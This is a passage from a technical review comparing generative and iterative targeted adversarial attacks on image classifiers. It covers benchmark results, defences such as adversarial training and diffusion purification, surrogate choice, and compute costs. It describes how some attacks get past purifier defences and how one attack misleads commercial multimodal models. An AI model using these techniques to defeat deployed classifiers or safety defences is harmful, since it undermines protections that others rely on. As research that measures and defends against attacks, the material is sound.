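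The ensemble tests don't provide a stronger iterative baseline. The basic ensemble attack succeeds on 99.7% of images against ResNet50 but on less than 1% against each transformer. AdaEA, which weights its surrogates adaptively, reaches only 19.9% against ResNet50 and 0.5% against VGG-16, both surrogates in the untargeted ensemble tests. None of the tests uses the logit attack with DI on several ResNets, the setting where Zhao, Liu and Larson found its clearest advantage over TTP.

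### Whether the generators faced the same test

The setup gives all attacks the same images, but it is doubtful that the generators and iterative attacks used the same targets. Wang and colleagues don't say which classes the generators covered or whether they trained new generators. Covering all the competition's targets with TTP would have required a lot of training, which they could have avoided by using Naseer and colleagues' released generators for the ten easier classes.

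The ResNet50 column suggests that the surrogates differed too. A TTP generator trained against ResNet50 normally succeeds on that network about 97% of the time, but in the benchmark TTP succeeds 71.1% of the time, slightly less often than on VGG-16. M3D also does slightly better on VGG-16 than on ResNet50. These generators were probably not trained against the exact ResNet50 used in the test. Wang and colleagues may have used released generators trained against the older ResNet50 weights, then tested them on a network with the newer ones. The generator table's caption also lacks the statement, included above the other two targeted tables used here, that the altered images come from ResNet50.

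The comparison between L2T and M3D is therefore not a controlled test of the two families. If M3D used the ten easier classes, matching the targets would probably widen L2T's lead. The effect of matching the surrogate is harder to predict, because these results don't show whether the newer weights would help or hurt M3D. L2T may also use more computation per step than the other iterative attacks, and the tables don't control for that.

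M3D may not be the strongest generator available either. The targeted table leaves out generators that cover many classes with one network, although these would suit the competition's varied targets best. One of them, TGAF, beat CFM combined with the everywhere scheme in a comparison by Liu, Peng and colleagues. Without TGAF and L2T in the same test, the benchmark can't show which family contains the best attack. It does show that generators don't always beat strong iterative attacks, since TTP and AIM both score lower on average than CFM.

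### TA-Bench and the untargeted comparison

An earlier benchmark, TA-Bench, matched the conditions more closely but did not measure targeted success. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes how it implemented more than 30 attacks and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet images that all the main victim models classified correctly. Perturbations were limited to ε = 8, and iterative attacks ran for 100 steps. Each victim model applied its usual resizing and cropping, which made the attacks slightly less effective.

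They compared generators with an iterative attack that used the same ResNet-152 surrogate. At each step, it adds random noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the result, and then computes a single gradient. It also uses a form of momentum.

The measure was the victim model's accuracy on the altered images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The table gives average accuracy (%) over three older convolutional networks (ResNet50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3), over four transformers (ViT, DeiT, BEiT and Swin), and over all ten victims.

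| Attack | Older convolutional networks | Transformers | All ten victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 6.8 | 45.8 | 31.1 |
| GAPF | 9.3 | 81.2 | 52.9 |
| BIA | 26.3 | 91.0 | 68.2 |
| CDA | 41.3 | 86.1 | 70.0 |
| TTP | 45.1 | 94.3 | 77.9 |
| C-GSP | 55.6 | 91.4 | 80.2 |

The best generator, GAPF, nearly matches the iterative attack on the older networks but falls far behind on transformers. Generators also fell further behind on transformers in the 2026 results. The comparison somewhat favours the iterative attack, because Li, Guo and colleagues chose its combination of transformations by testing many against the same ten networks. That choice is unlikely to explain the whole 22-point gap between the iterative attack and GAPF.

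TTP and C-GSP are at a further disadvantage because they aim for a particular label, while the measure counts any error. The results still give an upper bound on their targeted success, because every image was classified correctly before the attack, and any image that receives a wrong target label therefore lowers the victim's accuracy. TTP's targeted success rate is at most 100% minus that accuracy, or about 22% on average and 5.5% on ViT. There is no corresponding figure for a targeted version of the iterative attack.

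The untargeted rankings are a poor substitute for a targeted comparison. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, BFA is the best untargeted attack in the objective category, yet its targeted success averages only 3.7% on the seven unseen networks. OPS has the highest untargeted average of the input transformations but does much worse than L2T in targeted attacks. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the similarly named TAA-Bench, which covers ten attacks, including two generators, but also defines success as any misclassification.

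TA-Bench is more useful as a model for controlling the conditions. Li, Guo and colleagues found that three attacks that compute many gradients per step, including variance tuning, which computes 20, did worse than simple baselines that averaged the same number of gradients over randomly altered images. Adding NAA, a feature-level attack, to the plain loop lowered average victim accuracy from 91.6% to 72.7%, but adding it to the stronger iterative attack barely changed accuracy, which was 42.4% without NAA and 42.6% with it. Similar controls for L2T, CFM and the everywhere attack would show how much of their lead remains when every iterative attack uses the same transformations and number of gradients.

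## Adversarially trained and input-transforming defences

Effective defences reduce targeted success to almost nothing for both generators and iterative attacks. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, neither M3D, the best generator, nor L2T, the best iterative attack, exceeded 3.5% on four of the five defended victims, and the fifth defence barely worked. In 2021, Naseer and colleagues found a clear advantage for TTP on some defended networks, but those were only lightly defended, and the iterative attacks had probably stopped early.

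### How the defences work

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights. At each training step, the defender searches for the most damaging perturbation within a radius r, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation, y for the true label and L for the classification loss. The defender can measure the radius with the L∞ norm, which is also used for the attacker's budget, or with the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

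The other defences transform the image before or during classification:

- JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include much of the perturbation.
- Median blur replaces each pixel value with the median of the values around it.
- The neural representation purifier (NRP) is a separate network that learns to remove perturbations. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) does the same job, but it learns by making the classifier's deeper features for the cleaned image match those for the original photograph.
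- Diffusion purification, as in DiffPure, adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.
- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label.

### TTP's results on defended networks

Naseer and colleagues trained TTP and the older generators GAP and CDA against an ordinary ResNet50, then tested them on seven other ResNet50s that differed only in their training. One used AugMix, which mixes several randomly distorted copies of each training image. Two were trained on restyled photographs, one of them with ordinary photographs as well. The other four used adversarial training. The table gives each victim model's accuracy on unaltered images, then targeted success rates (%) at ε = 16 and ε = 32.

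| Victim's training | Accuracy | GAP | CDA | TTP | TTP, four ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.53 | 51.57 / 54.86 | 59.79 / 63.18 | 73.09 / 78.66 | 88.79 / 89.96 |
| Restyled and ordinary | 74.59 | 76.92 / 81.15 | 75.93 / 76.81 | 87.40 / 91.27 | 92.96 / 94.15 |
| Restyled only | 60.18 | 12.96 / 28.07 | 9.21 / 19.65 | 30.17 / 41.52 | 57.75 / 70.70 |
| Adversarial, L2 radius 0.1 | 74.78 | 23.41 / 59.04 | 23.89 / 57.54 | 45.40 / 75.97 | 74.95 / 90.42 |
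| Adversarial, L2 radius 0.5 | 73.16 | 0.92 / 16.53 | 1.18 / 16.07 | 1.99 / 30.94 | 7.62 / 58.25 |
| Adversarial, L∞ radius 0.5 | 73.73 | 1.88 / 26.32 | 2.10 / 27.60 | 4.63 / 46.82 | 14.23 / 70.22 |
| Adversarial, L∞ radius 1 | 72.05 | 0.34 / 6.36 | 0.39 / 6.74 | 0.56 / 16.35 | 1.24 / 34.21 |

TTP beats the older generators on every victim, but adversarial training stops most of its attacks at ε = 16. TTP succeeds 97.02% of the time against the ordinary ResNet50, but only 45.40% against one adversarially trained with an L2 radius of 0.1 and 1.99% against one trained with a radius of 0.5. The training reduces accuracy on unaltered images only slightly, from 76.15% to 74.78% and 73.16% respectively.

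These victims were trained on much smaller perturbations than TTP uses. The L∞ radii are on the 0 to 255 scale, so at ε = 16 TTP can change each pixel value 16 or 32 times as much as the training perturbations could. The L2 radii use pixel values between 0 and 1. On that scale, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 16/255 gives an L2 norm of about 24, or roughly 240 times the smaller L2 radius. TTP therefore achieved its 45.40% against a very weak defence, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against networks trained at larger radii.

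The main text compares TTP only with older generators, but the appendix adds iterative and feature-level attacks on some of the same victims. Of these attacks, FDA did best on the network with an L∞ radius of 0.5, with 0.6% at ε = 16 and 4.7% at ε = 32, while Po-Trip reached 0.3% and 0.7%. On the network with a radius of 1, no attack exceeded 0.4% at ε = 16. The appendix uses the smaller subset-source protocol, so its results aren't exactly comparable with those in the table, but TTP's lead over FDA at the smaller L∞ radius is probably real.

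These baselines probably also stopped early, so the size of this lead is unreliable, especially at ε = 32, where FDA's default run is too short to use the full perturbation budget.

TTP's success rate fell proportionally less than FDA's or Po-Trip's when the target network changed from DenseNet121 to a ResNet50 trained with AugMix. TTP fell from 84.4% to 72.7%, FDA from 48.3% to 20.3%, and Po-Trip from 18.2% to 5.5%. The AugMix network has the same architecture as the surrogate, so the change in training mattered more to these attacks than a change in architecture. TTP also trains on distorted images, which may be why its success rate fell less. A longer iterative run with diverse input might have had a smaller drop too, but Naseer and colleagues didn't test one.

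### JPEG compression, blur and purification

Naseer and colleagues also placed four input-transforming defences in front of ordinary VGG19 and DenseNet121 models: JPEG compression at 50% quality, a version of JPEG designed for neural networks, a 5×5 median blur and NRP. TTP again beat GAP and CDA against all four defences, but this test included no iterative attack.

Ordinary JPEG compression protected the networks least. NRP was the most effective defence up to ε = 16 but quickly failed at larger budgets, where median blur was more effective. Median blur also reduced accuracy on unaltered images the most, by 20.38 points for VGG19 and 13.38 for DenseNet121, compared with 2.24 and 2.63 for NRP.

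Smoothing may help attacks get through such defences, because a smooth perturbation has less fine detail for compression or blurring to remove. TTP smooths its output, and iterative attacks can do something similar through translation invariance, although the large kernels that work well against defended victims work poorly against undefended ones. Wang and colleagues found this trade-off in untargeted tests, where translation invariance misled a DiffPure-protected classifier on 32.3% of images, compared with 19.9% for diverse input. On an undefended Swin, translation invariance succeeded on only 19.0%, compared with 45.3% for diverse input. Testing an iterative attack tuned for undefended victims may therefore understate how well iterative attacks can perform against defended ones.

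### Targeted results on five defended victims

Unlike Naseer and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested 300-step iterative attacks and generators on the same five defended victims. The table gives targeted success rates (%). Two of the attacks are new here, and both change the surrogate. SASD-WS retrains it so that its loss varies less sharply, and MBA attacks several versions of it with slightly different weights. SVRE attacks several different networks together and is designed to reduce the disagreement between their gradients. The table leaves out OPS because its scores on defended networks appear to include all errors, not only those that produce the target class.

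| Attack | Family | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Iterative | 86.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| M3D | Generator | 80.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| SASD-WS | Iterative, altered surrogate | 76.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TTP | Generator | 57.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| MBA | Iterative, altered surrogate | 56.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
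| Everywhere | Iterative | 56.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| CFM | Feature-level | 54.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Logit | Iterative | 32.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ODI | Iterative | 31.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Logit margin | Iterative | 30.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| AIM | Generator | 30.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeCoWA | Iterative | 27.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FFT | Feature-level | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
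| Po-Trip | Iterative | 5.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SVRE | Iterative, several surrogates | 1.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

HGD gives almost no protection. Most of these attacks succeed more often against it than their average against the seven unseen, undefended networks. L2T's success rate rises from an average of 77.6% on those networks to 86.8% on HGD, and M3D's rises from 61.9% to 80.2%. The HGD results should therefore be grouped with those for undefended victims. Neither generative nor iterative attacks have a general advantage on HGD. L2T beats M3D, but TTP scores slightly higher than CFM and much higher than the logit attack.

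On the adversarially trained network, no attack in the table succeeds on more than 0.3% of the 1,000 test images, or three images. Ranking the attacks at this level isn't useful because one or two images could change the order.

A few more attacks succeeded against NRP and DiffPure. Against NRP, M3D succeeded on 35 images and L2T on 27. Against DiffPure, M3D succeeded on 17 and L2T on 29. If the two attacks' results were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about seven or eight images, so neither lead is convincing. TTP did better than the logit attack against both defences, with 18 images to none on NRP and 15 to one on DiffPure. But the benchmark's logit attack reached only 57.2% on its own surrogate, so it is a doubtful representative of iterative attacks.

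SVRE's 18.1% success rate against NRP is far above every other result for that defence. This is hard to explain, since SVRE succeeded on only 9.2% of images against the undefended ResNet50. Because SVRE's rate is this high on only one defence, the result needs a repeat run before it counts as evidence for iterative attacks.

Randomised smoothing is the only defence on which all three generators scored above every iterative and feature-level attack except OPS. Together, the generators had nine successes in 3,000 attempts, while the other 15 attacks in the input and objective categories had two in 15,000. The difference is larger than chance would normally produce, but it may come from the choice of targets. The smoothed classifier mislabelled at least 26% of images under every untargeted attack. If it tended to label noisy images as one of the generators' target classes, a few of those errors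 would count as successes.

The uncertainty about the generators' targets and surrogates also affects the results for the other defences. None of these experiments compares a generator with a converged iterative attack using the same surrogate, targets and defended victims. The benchmark comes closest, but most of its results are too close to zero to distinguish generative from iterative attacks.

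### Whether ε = 16 overstates transfer

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that untargeted tests at ε = 16 overstate how well attacks transfer. A perturbation of that size can damage an image enough to cause errors in many networks, even if they share no weakness. The paper's main protocol therefore uses untargeted attacks at ε = 4.

In Wang and colleagues' untargeted results, the plain iterative loop misled the adversarially trained victim 39.7% of the time, and L2T raised this only to 48.6%. The victim probably gets many images wrong even without an attack. When L2T had to produce a particular label on the same network, it succeeded 0.2% of the time, so the untargeted rate would greatly overstate how often an attacker could choose the label.

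The objection is weaker for targeted attacks, because random damage rarely produces a chosen label and success rates on well-defended victims are close to zero at ε = 16. The paper accepts ε = 16 for targeted tests partly for this reason. A larger budget is more of a concern, because it can make a defence that works at the usual budget look easy to defeat. At ε = 32, TTP's success rate on the network with an L2 radius of 0.5 rises from 1.99% to 30.94%.

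The paper also recommends comparing ordinary and robust networks with the same architecture, because attacks may not transfer between similar designs when only one network is robust. Naseer and colleagues' test on seven ResNet50s already makes this kind of comparison. Their results support the point, as their generators transferred far better to an undefended DenseNet121 than to a ResNet50 adversarially trained with an L2 radius of 0.5.

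A low transfer rate can mean that the attack transfers badly or that the victim is hard to attack by any method. To distinguish these, the paper divides the transfer rate by the success rate of an attack made directly on the victim:

normalised transfer = transfer success rate / direct success rate

Wang and colleagues report near-zero targeted transfer rates on their defended victims but no direct targeted attacks on them, so the low rates could be because the attacks transfer poorly or because the victims are hard to attack even directly. Normalised transfer, the transfer success rate divided by the direct success rate, would help distinguish the two. If a targeted attack succeeds on 2% of images by transfer and on 100% directly, normalised transfer is 2%, and almost all the difficulty lies in transferring the attack. If the direct attack succeeds on only 4%, normalised transfer is 50%,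 and the victim itself is the main obstacle.

Results under the stricter protocol don't show whether generative or iterative attacks are stronger. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* lists only one existing attack, FAP, as generative, and doesn't test TTP, C-GSP or M3D. It also excludes attacks that use several surrogate models, the setting in which the logit attack had its largest lead over TTP.

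### Attacks that use a defended surrogate

The weak results on defended victims may say more about the surrogate than about the attack. Attackers who expect a defence can build a similar one into their surrogate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* does this with an iterative attack called PGDTransfer, which works as follows:

1. Pass the current image through a purifier and then a classifier, several times with different random noise.
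2. Average the losses from these passes.
3. Compute the gradient of the average through both networks, update the image, and clip the result to the budget.

If ωₖ is the random noise in pass k, F is the purifier and classifier together, and y* is the label used in the loss, the average is

J(x′) = (1/K) Σₖ L( F(x′; ωₖ), y* )

The surrogate purifier is DDIM, a diffusion purifier that leaves enough memory to compute the gradient. Many others tend to run out of memory at this step. At ε = 4, PGDTransfer had an average success rate of 80.4% against eight other purifiers, including JPEG compression, simple filters and DiffPure.

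This result comes from a much easier test than the benchmark's targeted one. The attack needed only to cause an error, and the surrogate and victim used the same classifier, so only the purifier was unfamiliar. The result still suggests that an attacker who includes a purifier when crafting the attack could do much better than the 2.9% that L2T achieved against DiffPure. A generator could also be trained through a purifier, but this would require enough memory for both networks. Neither the 2021 tests nor the benchmark's main generators used this kind of training.

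The surrogate also matters for untargeted attacks on other defences. In the benchmark, the momentum attack from an ordinary ResNet50 misled the adversarially trained victim on 40.6% of images and the smoothed victim on 27.4%. The DRA attack first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients point towards images more typical of each class. With this surrogate, the two rates rose to 70.8% and 85.7%. No generator in the untargeted tests exceeded 46% on either victim. Fine-tuning the surrogate therefore helped more than using any of those generators, although a generator trained against DRA's surrogate might also improve.

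*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates more systematically. They prepared both versions of 36 architectures, producing the adversarially trained ones with a fast method that updates the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient computation. For the transfer test, they chose four architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in both versions. They attacked 2,000 images at ε = 16 with an untargeted momentum attack that averages gradients between a black image and the input. The table gives the victims' average accuracy (%), so lower numbers mean better transfer.

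| Surrogate | Adversarially trained victims | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Attacks on adversarially trained victims lower accuracy by 35 points more when the surrogate was also adversarially trained. The victims' errors on unaltered images can't explain this difference, because both kinds of surrogate were tested on the same victims. Adversarially trained surrogates also do better against ordinary victims, but only by about 6 points. Awad and colleagues found the same advantage when the surrogate was a convolutional network and the victim a transformer, and vice versa.

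Their attacks were untargeted, so the size of the effect may not carry over to targeted attacks. The result still shows that using an ordinary ResNet50 against a robust victim, as both the 2021 test and the benchmark did, is a poor way to measure the damage a prepared attacker could do.

### A slightly robust surrogate against ordinary victims

Adversarially training the surrogate can also help attacks on undefended victims. Zeng and colleagues repeated their targeted tests with a ResNet50 surrogate adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 0.01, a tenth of the smallest L2 radius in Naseer and colleagues' tests. The table gives targeted success rates (%) at ε = 16 against four undefended victims, first with the ordinary surrogate and then with the slightly robust one.

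| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet121 | VGG16 | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 3.9 / 14.4 | 44.9 / 59.0 | 30.5 / 24.8 | 5.2 / 6.6 | 21.1 / 26.2 |
| Logit | 9.1 / 26.1 | 70.0 / 78.6 | 61.9 / 55.9 | 13.4 / 23.2 | 38.6 / 46.0 |
| Margin | 10.9 / 26.8 | 70.8 / 82.3 | 61.2 / 55.6 | 16.5 / 25.3 | 39.9 / 47.5 |
| SupHigh | 9.9 / 21.4 | 74.2 / 80.7 | 62.5 / 67.8 | 17.1 / 29.1 | 40.9 / 49.7 |
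| SU | 11.1 / 27.6 | 72.5 / 79.9 | 63.9 / 56.8 | 21.3 / 24.5 | 42.2 / 47.2 |
| CFM | 41.4 / 51.8 | 83.3 / 85.6 | 77.2 / 74.7 | 41.5 / 47.5 | 60.9 / 64.9 |
| CFM + everywhere | 55.3 / 58.3 | 87.7 / 86.9 | 81.9 / 79.1 | 54.2 / 60.2 | 69.8 / 71.2 |

The slightly robust surrogate nearly triples the logit attack's success on Inception-v3, but it lowers success on VGG16 by 6 points. Of the attacks in the table, only SupHigh does better against VGG16 with this surrogate. Adversarial training may remove features that the ordinary ResNet50 shares with VGG16 while strengthening others that it shares with Inception-v3 and Swin. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

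The average gain is smaller for stronger attacks, falling from 7.4 points for the logit attack to 4.0 for CFM and 1.4 for CFM with the everywhere scheme. The fine-tuning results in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* follow a similar pattern on DenseNet121. With the ordinary surrogate, AaF improves the logit attack from 70.0% to 78.6%. With the slightly robust surrogate, the logit attack alone reaches 78.6%, AaF adds only 0.7 points, and FFT lowers the rate to 76.0%. Better surrogates and better iterative methods therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit.

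With an ordinary ResNet50 as the surrogate, the logit attack trails TTP by roughly 17 points on average over these four victims, after allowing for TTP's easier target classes. The slightly robust surrogate narrows this gap by 7.4 points. But TTP used only the ordinary ResNet50, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that iterative attacks make better use of their surrogate.

A fair test would involve training TTP and a stronger generator against the slightly robust ResNet50 and comparing them with the logit attack and CFM on the same ten target classes. TTP could gain as much on Inception-v3 as the logit attack did, or it could gain less, as CFM did, because TTP already transfers to that network fairly well from an ordinary surrogate. Adding victims trained at several larger radii would show whether either family of attacks, generative or iterative, benefits more from a robust surrogate when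 the victim is also robust.

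## Compute, training data and the number of target classes

Retraining TTP against the slightly robust ResNet50 would take ten new generators, while the logit attack could use that surrogate immediately. TTP does almost all of its computation before it alters the first image, whereas the logit attack's computation grows with every image. A comparison at equal compute is therefore well defined only once the experimenter specifies the number of images and target classes.

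### Where the costs meet

Zhao, Liu and Larson report that the 300-step logit attack takes about three seconds per image. They ran it in batches of 20 on a Tesla P100, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2016. At that speed, the 1,000 competition images take about 50 minutes, whether they share one target or each have a different one.

Naseer and colleagues give TTP's training settings but no training time. Both attacks need forward-and-backward passes through the surrogate, so counting these passes still allows a rough comparison. The counts below are estimates from the published settings.

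In each of the 20 epochs, the surrogate processes 50,000 altered source images and as many distorted copies, so training one generator takes 20 × 50,000 × 2 = 2 million passes. The logit attack takes 300 passes per image. The number of images per target at which the costs meet is

N = training cost / (iterative cost per image − generator cost per image)

Once trained, a generator needs no passes through the surrogate, so N is 2,000,000 / 300, or about 6,700 images. The everywhere attack runs for 200 steps with ten images per step, or 2,000 passes per image, which lowers N to 1,000.

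*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) calculates a break-even point from the same three quantities, measured in time, for Tricker, a generator that disguises AI-generated images. Training took less than 2.5 hours on average. Once trained, Tricker was between 28 and 1,195 times as fast as MIG, an iterative attack, depending on the detector under attack. This range is too wide for a single break-even point to apply to every surrogate.

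The table gives the estimated passes, in millions, for three tests that appear in the literature.

| Test | Logit | Everywhere | TTP, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, each with its own target | 0.3 | 2 | up to 2,000 |
| 1,000 images, ten targets each | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 49,950 images for each of ten targets | 150 | 1,000 | 20 |

TTP needs the least compute in the last test, by a factor of more than seven. If every image had a different target, it would need up to about 6,700 times as much compute as the logit attack. At the P100's speed, the surrogate passes for 1,000 generators would take about 230 days. Zeng and colleagues used four surrogates, so they would have needed 4,000 generators to include TTP in their random-target test.

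If the iterative attack gets exactly as many passes as TTP's training used, it can run about 40 steps per image in the last test, which is too few for the logit attack to converge. It can run 2,000 steps with 1,000 images and ten targets each, and up to two million with a different target for every image. If the iterative baselines in Naseer and colleagues' large test ran for 10 or 20 steps, they used a quarter to a half of TTP's passes. In that case, the test was closer to equal compute than it would have been with converged baselines.

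Zeng and colleagues' comparison on ten targets happens to be nearly matched in compute. Running the everywhere scheme on 1,000 images for each target takes about as many surrogate passes as training the ten TTP generators did. CFM's advantage over TTP in that test therefore doesn't come from using more surrogate passes.

### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission is the generator's own computation. Training also runs 2 million images through the generator and computes gradients for its weights. If each of those passes took as much compute as a pass through the surrogate, the break-even point with the logit attack would double to about 13,300 images. TTP also sends target-class images through the surrogate, without a backward pass. Image size also affects compute, as does diverse input, which enlarges the image at some steps.

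A measured training time also suggests that the estimate is too favourable to generators. *S⁴ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that training one M3D generator takes about ten hours. The paper's own iterative attack, also called S⁴ST, takes 1.45 seconds per image for 900 steps, so the total times would be equal at about 25,000 images per target. Counting passes alone would give a break-even point of about 2,200 images for TTP against a 900-step attack. Part of the difference arises because M3D trains against two discriminators.

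The estimate is also based on both attacks' usual settings, but either can be stopped early. One epoch of TTP training takes 100,000 passes, as many as the logit attack uses on only 333 images. A TTP generator trained for one epoch beat fully trained GAP and CDA generators, though not a fully trained TTP generator. Stopping the logit attack at 100 steps instead of 300 would raise the break-even point to 20,000 images and lower the attack's success rate by about 9 points when transferring from ResNet50 to DenseNet121. A break-even point is therefore meaningful only alongside the success rates each attack reaches with that much compute.

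Not every attacker has to train a generator, since anyone can download Naseer and colleagues' generators for the ten usual classes. The computation for an iterative attack can be reused only by attackers who want the same altered images. Zeng and colleagues concede that trained generators are much more efficient per image.

### One generator for several classes

A conditional generator such as C-GSP spreads its training compute over all the classes it covers. Yang and colleagues covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 20 generators, while TTP would need 1,000. But each C-GSP generator trains on the full ImageNet training set of 1.2 million images, so one epoch for all 20 takes about 24 million surrogate passes if each image goes through once. That is about an eightieth of the compute needed to fully train 1,000 TTP generators, and ten epochs would take about an eighth.

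For the 1,000 competition images, the logit attack still needs far less compute, at 300,000 passes, than a single epoch of C-GSP training, which would take 80 times as many. The two methods would need the same number of passes if 80,000 images were attacked for each epoch of training, but with C-GSP these images could have any mixture of targets. An attacker who expects many requests for unpredictable labels would therefore find C-GSP much more useful than TTP.

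The saving seems to come with a lower success rate. Zeng and colleagues found that C-GSP scored lower than TTP, and they attribute this to the limited capacity of a single network. That would also limit how many classes it can usefully cover. But C-GSP and TTP use different losses and training images, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of sharing a network alone. Training the same generator, with the same loss and data, on one, ten and fifty classes would isolate that effect. Reported success rates for newer conditional generators are much higher than for C-GSP, which suggests that some of its weakness had other causes.

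### Measured time against success

Time per image is a poor predictor of an iterative attack's success. Liu and colleagues timed several input transformations over 900 steps on an RTX 4090, a faster GPU than the P100. They used ResNet50 as the surrogate, set ε to 16 and gave each image its assigned competition target. All the attacks used momentum, translation invariance and a calibrated cross-entropy loss. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the same study, used the same GPU model and number of steps.

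The table gives targeted success rates (%), averaged over seven convolutional networks and seven transformers, and the time per image in seconds in both versions. SI averages gradients over five copies of the image with scaled pixel values. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image. T-Aug and H-Aug use random combinations of transformations that shift the surrogate's attention.

| Transformation | Success | Seconds, earlier version | Seconds, later version |
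|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.24 |
| SI | 4.4 | 4.24 | 6.11 |
| DI | 22.4 | 0.29 | 1.44 |
| RDI | 27.3 | 0.29 | 1.24 |
| ODI | 58.1 | 4.08 | 5.11 |
| BSR | 60.0 | 1.14 | 1.84 |
| T-Aug | 65.5 | – | 1.33 |
| H-Aug | 68.8 | – | 5.64 |
| S⁴ST | 79.8, later 83.0 | 0.41 | 1.45 |

In the later version, S⁴ST takes as long as DI and succeeds almost four times as often. In most steps, it resizes the image by a random factor between 1/1.7 and 1.7. It enlarges the image by cropping a patch and stretching it to the original size, so the surrogate never processes a bigger image. S⁴ST also resizes six blocks of the image separately and adds a random flip or colour change.

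Measured times depend on the set-up. Without any transformation, the attack took 0.28 seconds in the earlier version and 1.24 in the later one. The attacks rank similarly by time in both versions, but the ratios between them differ. ODI took 15 times as long as the attack without a transformation in the earlier version and only four times as long in the later one. The later version fixed the batch size at ten so that every attack would fit in memory. Small batches can leave a fast GPU partly idle, which would make attacks that need little compute look relatively slow. A break-even point based on measured time would also depend on the set-up, which is a good reason to report the number of passes as well.

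Liu and colleagues also ran each attack with ten transformed copies per step, which gives ten times as many gradients. ODI rose from 73.7% to 87.0% on the convolutional victims and from 42.5% to 63.6% on the transformers. S⁴ST reached 92.3% and 73.8% with one copy, and it beat every other transformation they tested even when the others used ten. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on extra gradients, but it may depend partly on tuning, since a wider range of sizes alone raised DI from 22.4% to 36.6%.

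Liu and colleagues tuned S⁴ST's settings by running 100 trials on 50 images, which took two and a quarter hours, about as long as attacking 5,600 images. They did this once for all target classes and reused the settings for other surrogates. They scored the trials on transformed copies of the images using only the surrogate, so they needed no access to a victim model.

More steps don't always help. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested an iterative attack designed to make six commercial models that interpret images and text respond to one image as if it were another. With 100 image pairs per model, mean success rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400 and was 84.5% at 500. Differences of 1 to 3 points are small for samples of this size, so the results fit a plateau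 after 300 steps better than a real decline. However, Liu and colleagues found substantial gains between 300 and 900 steps for strong transformations such as S⁴ST on ImageNet classifiers. This is probably because an attack that varies its input more needs more steps to find a pattern that works across all the variations.

### Data as a separate cost

An attacker with plenty of computing power may still lack suitable images. TTP's 50,000 source images are fairly easy to replace, since paintings worked about as well as photographs. The 1,300 images of the target class are harder to replace if the label is unusual. Naseer and colleagues say they used these images without their original labels, but someone still had to know that all 1,300 showed the same class. Generators trained with a calibrated cross-entropy don't need target-class images, while FDA's classifiers need both these and labelled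 images of other classes.

CFM needs only the other images in its batch, and the logit attack needs no extra images. Both still depend on ImageNet's labelled photographs, because their surrogate was trained on them to recognise the target class, as the victims were. Liu and colleagues object that generators trained on a victim's own training data break the rules of a black-box test. That objection applies in part to every attack compared here, because a surrogate trained on that data gives the attacker some of the same information through its weights.

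The table shows the extra images used and the targeted success rates for attacks that Liu and colleagues tested on the ten usual target classes, with ResNet50 as the surrogate model. The success rates (%) are averages over their ten undefended victim models (five convolutional networks and five transformers).

| Attack | Extra images | Use of the images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| S⁴ST | None | – | 85.5 |
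| SASD-WS | 1.2 million | Retraining the surrogate | 75.7 |
| CFM | Others in the batch | Mixing features | 75.4 |
| M3D | 50,000 | Training one generator per class | 69.7 |
| DRA | 1.2 million | Retraining the surrogate | 60.6 |
| ODI | None | – | 57.8 |
| TTP | 50,000 | Training one generator per class | 39.8 |
| C-GSP | 1.2 million | Training a shared generator | 32.1 |
| SU | None | – | 25.6 |

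Attacks without extra images rank both first and last, so the amount of data doesn't determine the ranking. M3D and TTP use the same number of source images and differ by 30 points. SASD-WS and DRA need the most data, but they retrain the surrogate only once and can then attack any class, so their training compute doesn't grow with the number of targets.

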